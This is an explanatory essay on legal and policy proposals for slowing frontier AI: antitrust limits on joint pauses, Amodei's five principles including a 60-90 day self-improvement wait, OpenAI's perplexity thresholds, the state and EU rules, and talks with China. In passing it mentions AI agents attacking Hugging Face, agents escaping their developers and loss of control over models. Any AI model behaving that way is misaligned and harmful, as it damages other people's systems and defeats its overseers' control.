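The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some agreements as illegal "per se", without hearing the justification. The classic example is a deal between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could easily count as such a deal, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

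Safety may not be a defence in an antitrust case, even if the judge considers it. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act itself. Companies that lose can owe three times the damage they caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

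Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop developing similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The companies face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to stop, but a great deal if they sign a contract with one another. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still halt its competitors' work. The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause reliable would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

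In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a related kind of agreement. They had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would be agreeing to take more care, but a shared safety standard can still become the most that any company does if none sees a reason to exceed it.

In September Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and needed no waiver to do so. The talks reportedly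 covered an industry standards body (Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*).

Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because they may have meant different kinds of cooperation. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Official guidance from 2014 already reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that this guidance doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Bloomberg reported in September that the proposal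 had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The exemption would let one developer warn another that its agents had escaped, but as described it wouldn't let the two agree to delay their next models.

Legal uncertainty discourages even the safer kind of cooperation. Just Security reports that company lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. The lawyers have some reason to be cautious. By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, plaintiffs had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI under a newer name), alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI down at the expense of their paying subscribers (ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). The public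 record offers little support for this claim, since the companies' pauses that summer followed their own security failures.

A statute would remove most of the problem, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its rivals. In June, Felstead called a statute the cleanest solution but thought Congress was unlikely to act soon.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published an outline of such a statute for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes its five principles in some detail:

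- **Risk assessment.** Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** A government agency or an approved third party would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release or stop the company from training it or using it internally.
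- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic has given METR would become compulsory at every frontier company.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier.** A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet the safety and security standards for that level. If it didn't, the authorities could stop the company from training or deploying it.

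In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that the government should be able to block the release of an unsafe one. That power would not have covered the model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI had not released it. By November, Amodei wanted the law to cover training and internal use as well.

He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he opposes shielding companies from lawsuits just because they complied with it. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points.

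Others doubt that Anthropic will fight for the plan. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the essay but pointed out that the company had so far backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Amodei has promised to make legislation one of his top priorities. Anthropic's response to a bill that contains his five principles will be better evidence of its commitment than the essay is.

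### The 60–90 day waiting period

The waiting period is the only one of the five principles that sets a limit in days. A company that finishes a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities couldn't use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An agency could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Amodei compares the delay to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away, as quoted in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). People would use the time to test the new model and improve its safeguards.

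A simple model shows when this would matter. Suppose the next model needs *T* days of research with the old model's help, and the new model makes research *s* times as fast. With no waiting period, the work takes *T* / *s* days. With a wait of *W* days (and *T* longer than *W*), researchers use the old model for *W* days and finish the rest at the higher speed, which takes *W* + (*T* − *W*) / *s* days in all. The rule therefore adds

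delay = *W* × (1 − 1/*s*).

| How much the new model speeds up research | Delay with a 60-day wait | Delay with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule would limit a chain of models that each build the next to at most four to six generations a year, however fast AI became. Its appeal is that it would slow progress only a little while AI is a modest help to researchers, and much more once AI does most of the research.

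Even so, the limit isn't tight. Anthropic already releases a new top model about every 11 weeks, and the rule doesn't limit how much more capable each generation can be. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The agency's power to lengthen the wait may therefore matter more than the initial 60 to 90 days.

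A company could avoid the rule by training a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as significantly more capable than the last. To prevent that, the agency could compare each model with the last one that had completed its wait. Policing what researchers use a model for would be harder. If safety research were exempt, as it is under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, it would be hard to separate from capability research, because a tool that runs experiments faster helps with both. Embedded evaluators could check the records of how researchers used a model, but they would often have to judge an experiment's purpose as well as its date.

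A rule that covers research but not release also leaves a gap. A company could sell its new model while its own researchers were still waiting to use it, and a foreign developer could immediately start using the model for AI research.

### OpenAI's moving limits

Altman and Brockman's post appeared within hours of Amodei's essay. They propose limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, it would have to show that people can reliably monitor the model's behaviour, which has become harder as models have improved.

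OpenAI's proposal builds on a 22 November essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI favours using perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other tests to decide where a threshold lies.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives the *N* tokens of a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, each based on the tokens before it, then

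perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options each time.

Perplexity has several weaknesses as a legal standard. It depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096. If one splits the sentence into four tokens and the other into six, their perplexities are 8 and 4, although they predicted the sentence equally well. Regulators could correct for this by counting characters instead of tokens, but they would also have to choose the test passages and make sure no company had trained on them.

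According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, Pachocki himself accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could let a model reason for longer, or give it better tools, and make it much more capable without changing its perplexity. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from the company's internal code.

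Altman and Brockman also leave open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific, suggesting an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability, backed by an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect systems and require audits.

| | Amodei's principles | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Risk, capability and time since training ended | Perplexity, other tests and how well people can monitor the model |
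| Restricts | Release, training, internal use and use in AI research | Progress beyond successive thresholds |
| Enforcer | A government agency, with approved auditors and embedded evaluators | Not decided |
| Likely evasion | Many small upgrades, or capability work presented as safety research | Gains from reasoning and tools that perplexity doesn't capture |

Both plans depend on someone judging whether a model is safe enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists can't yet do this reliably, so companies might continue dangerous work with official approval. Their objection applies to OpenAI's thresholds and most of Amodei's principles, but it is weaker against the waiting period, which applies whether or not the tests find a problem.

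### What the existing rules can do

The rules already in place are more modest than these proposals. The newest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

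| Rule | Developers it reaches | What it requires | Can it slow them down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The five leading American developers, and the chipmaker Nvidia | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| State laws in California, New York (from January 2027) and Illinois | Large frontier developers operating in the state | Disclosure of safety procedures, and incident reports | No |
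| European Union's AI Act | Any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most powerful models | It can block a release, but doesn't limit the pace of research |

Amodei calls the three state laws transparency legislation, and Anthropic supported all of them. California's took effect first, in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. At its May revenue rate, Anthropic earned that much about every 11 minutes, so the fine alone wouldn't deter a company that expected to gain much by rushing. According to Quartz, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 to tie penalties to worldwide revenue instead.

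The EU has more power. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $1.4 billion for a company with revenue of $47 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Unlike the American rules, the Act clearly covers Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, but officials can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Act also mostly exempts research and development before release, when a runaway cycle of self-improvement would happen.

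On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government used its export-control powers to prohibit the company from giving foreign nationals access to the model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw it from public use, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The order shows that the government can act within days. But export controls weren't designed for judging whether a model is safe, and an order against one company leaves its rivals free to continue.

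*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveys American and foreign rules and finds four recurring requirements: developers must have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and mitigate them. Governments are thus converging on how developers should manage risk, but not on a limit to how fast they can develop AI.

### Whether Congress will act

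In September OpenAI said it supported a federal framework proposed by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, and was open to a Senate plan from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Trahan's FRONTIER Act sorts developers by revenue and spending. A summary from her office defines catastrophic risk partly by scale, as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Developers would have to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if no harm resulted.

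A law will be more likely once Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, but Trump can still veto one (Punto Informatico, *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*). Enacting it would require him to change his mind or two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

Trump's main objection is that slowing down could hand the race to China, so it matters how much a rule would delay American developers. If AI doubles the speed of research every year, a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep researchers working at the speed of two or three months earlier, which is 11% to 16% slower. American developers would lose roughly six to eight weeks a year. With a lead of about seven months, they could accept that delay for a year or two, and for longer if Chinese developers also slowed because they had less to copy. But if AI sped up research much faster than a doubling each year, the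 same rule could use up the lead within months.

Other critics think the companies are asking for protection from competitors. Fortune (2026) reported in August that former White House AI adviser David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said a few companies with aligned commercial interests shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers.

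The criticism applies better to some rules than to others. The waiting period would burden the leading companies most, and a start-up without a frontier model would lose nothing under it. Audits are a greater concern because a small company may pay nearly as much for one as a large company does, though size thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act and California's law can exempt small companies. Security standards could do the most damage to competition. A rule that required every frontier developer to keep its model's parameters secret would in effect ban open-weight frontier models, which compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's products.

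The American Conservative also questions the independence of METR. One of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's risk reports suggests it can be independent anyway. But a law would be easier to trust if a public agency, rather than the company, chose the evaluators.

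Some legislators think pacing is too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules. According to Common Dreams, Sanders argues that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not merely slow down. Amodei answers that people can build such systems safely if they go slowly enough. If he is wrong, a 90-day wait only postpones the disaster. But the ban would have the same difficulty as OpenAI's limits, because officials would have to predict when a system would reach superhuman ability, and an American ban would not bind China.

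### An agreement with China

On 25 September, after Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may build. Seven weeks after the announcement, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Beijing promised countermeasures.

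A hotline could still be useful. If a swarm of agents attacked computers in both countries, each government could tell the other that it hadn't ordered the attack. But a hotline depends on each side being willing to report its own failures, and a treaty to slow down would require far more openness.

Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" in June and cited arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the best-known of these agreements in 1987 and destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. The missiles could be counted, and their destruction was permanent. Inspectors watched them being destroyed and stood at the gates of missile factories.

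Chips and data centres are also easy to count. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, and a cluster of that size draws well over 100 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the buildings and the power lines. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that an inspectorate could track computing power and energy use. But inspectors outside a data centre can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and they could miss experiments spread across many smaller sites.

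Better methods would also weaken any fixed limit on computing power. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI's researchers estimated, a developer two years from now could match today's result with an eighth of the computing power, so the treaty's limit would have to fall regularly.

Inspectors inside the laboratories would learn much more, but neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors the access that METR has at Anthropic. A visitor who can check whether a training run is safe can also learn how it works. Chips that report their own location would reveal less. The Chip Security Act, one of the American chip bills that Amodei supports, would require them. Chinese regulators are already suspicious of such features and summoned Nvidia in 2025 to ask whether its H20 chips contained back doors.

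The hardest disagreement is over the American lead that a slowdown would preserve. If the United States and China slowed equally from where they are now, the United States would stay about seven months ahead. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", and Mowshowitz asks for two more chip bills, so Chinese critics have reason to see a slowdown as another form of containment. Beijing would probably want more access to chips in exchange for slowing down. Amodei's plan rules that out because it relies on the American lead to give the United States room to slow down.
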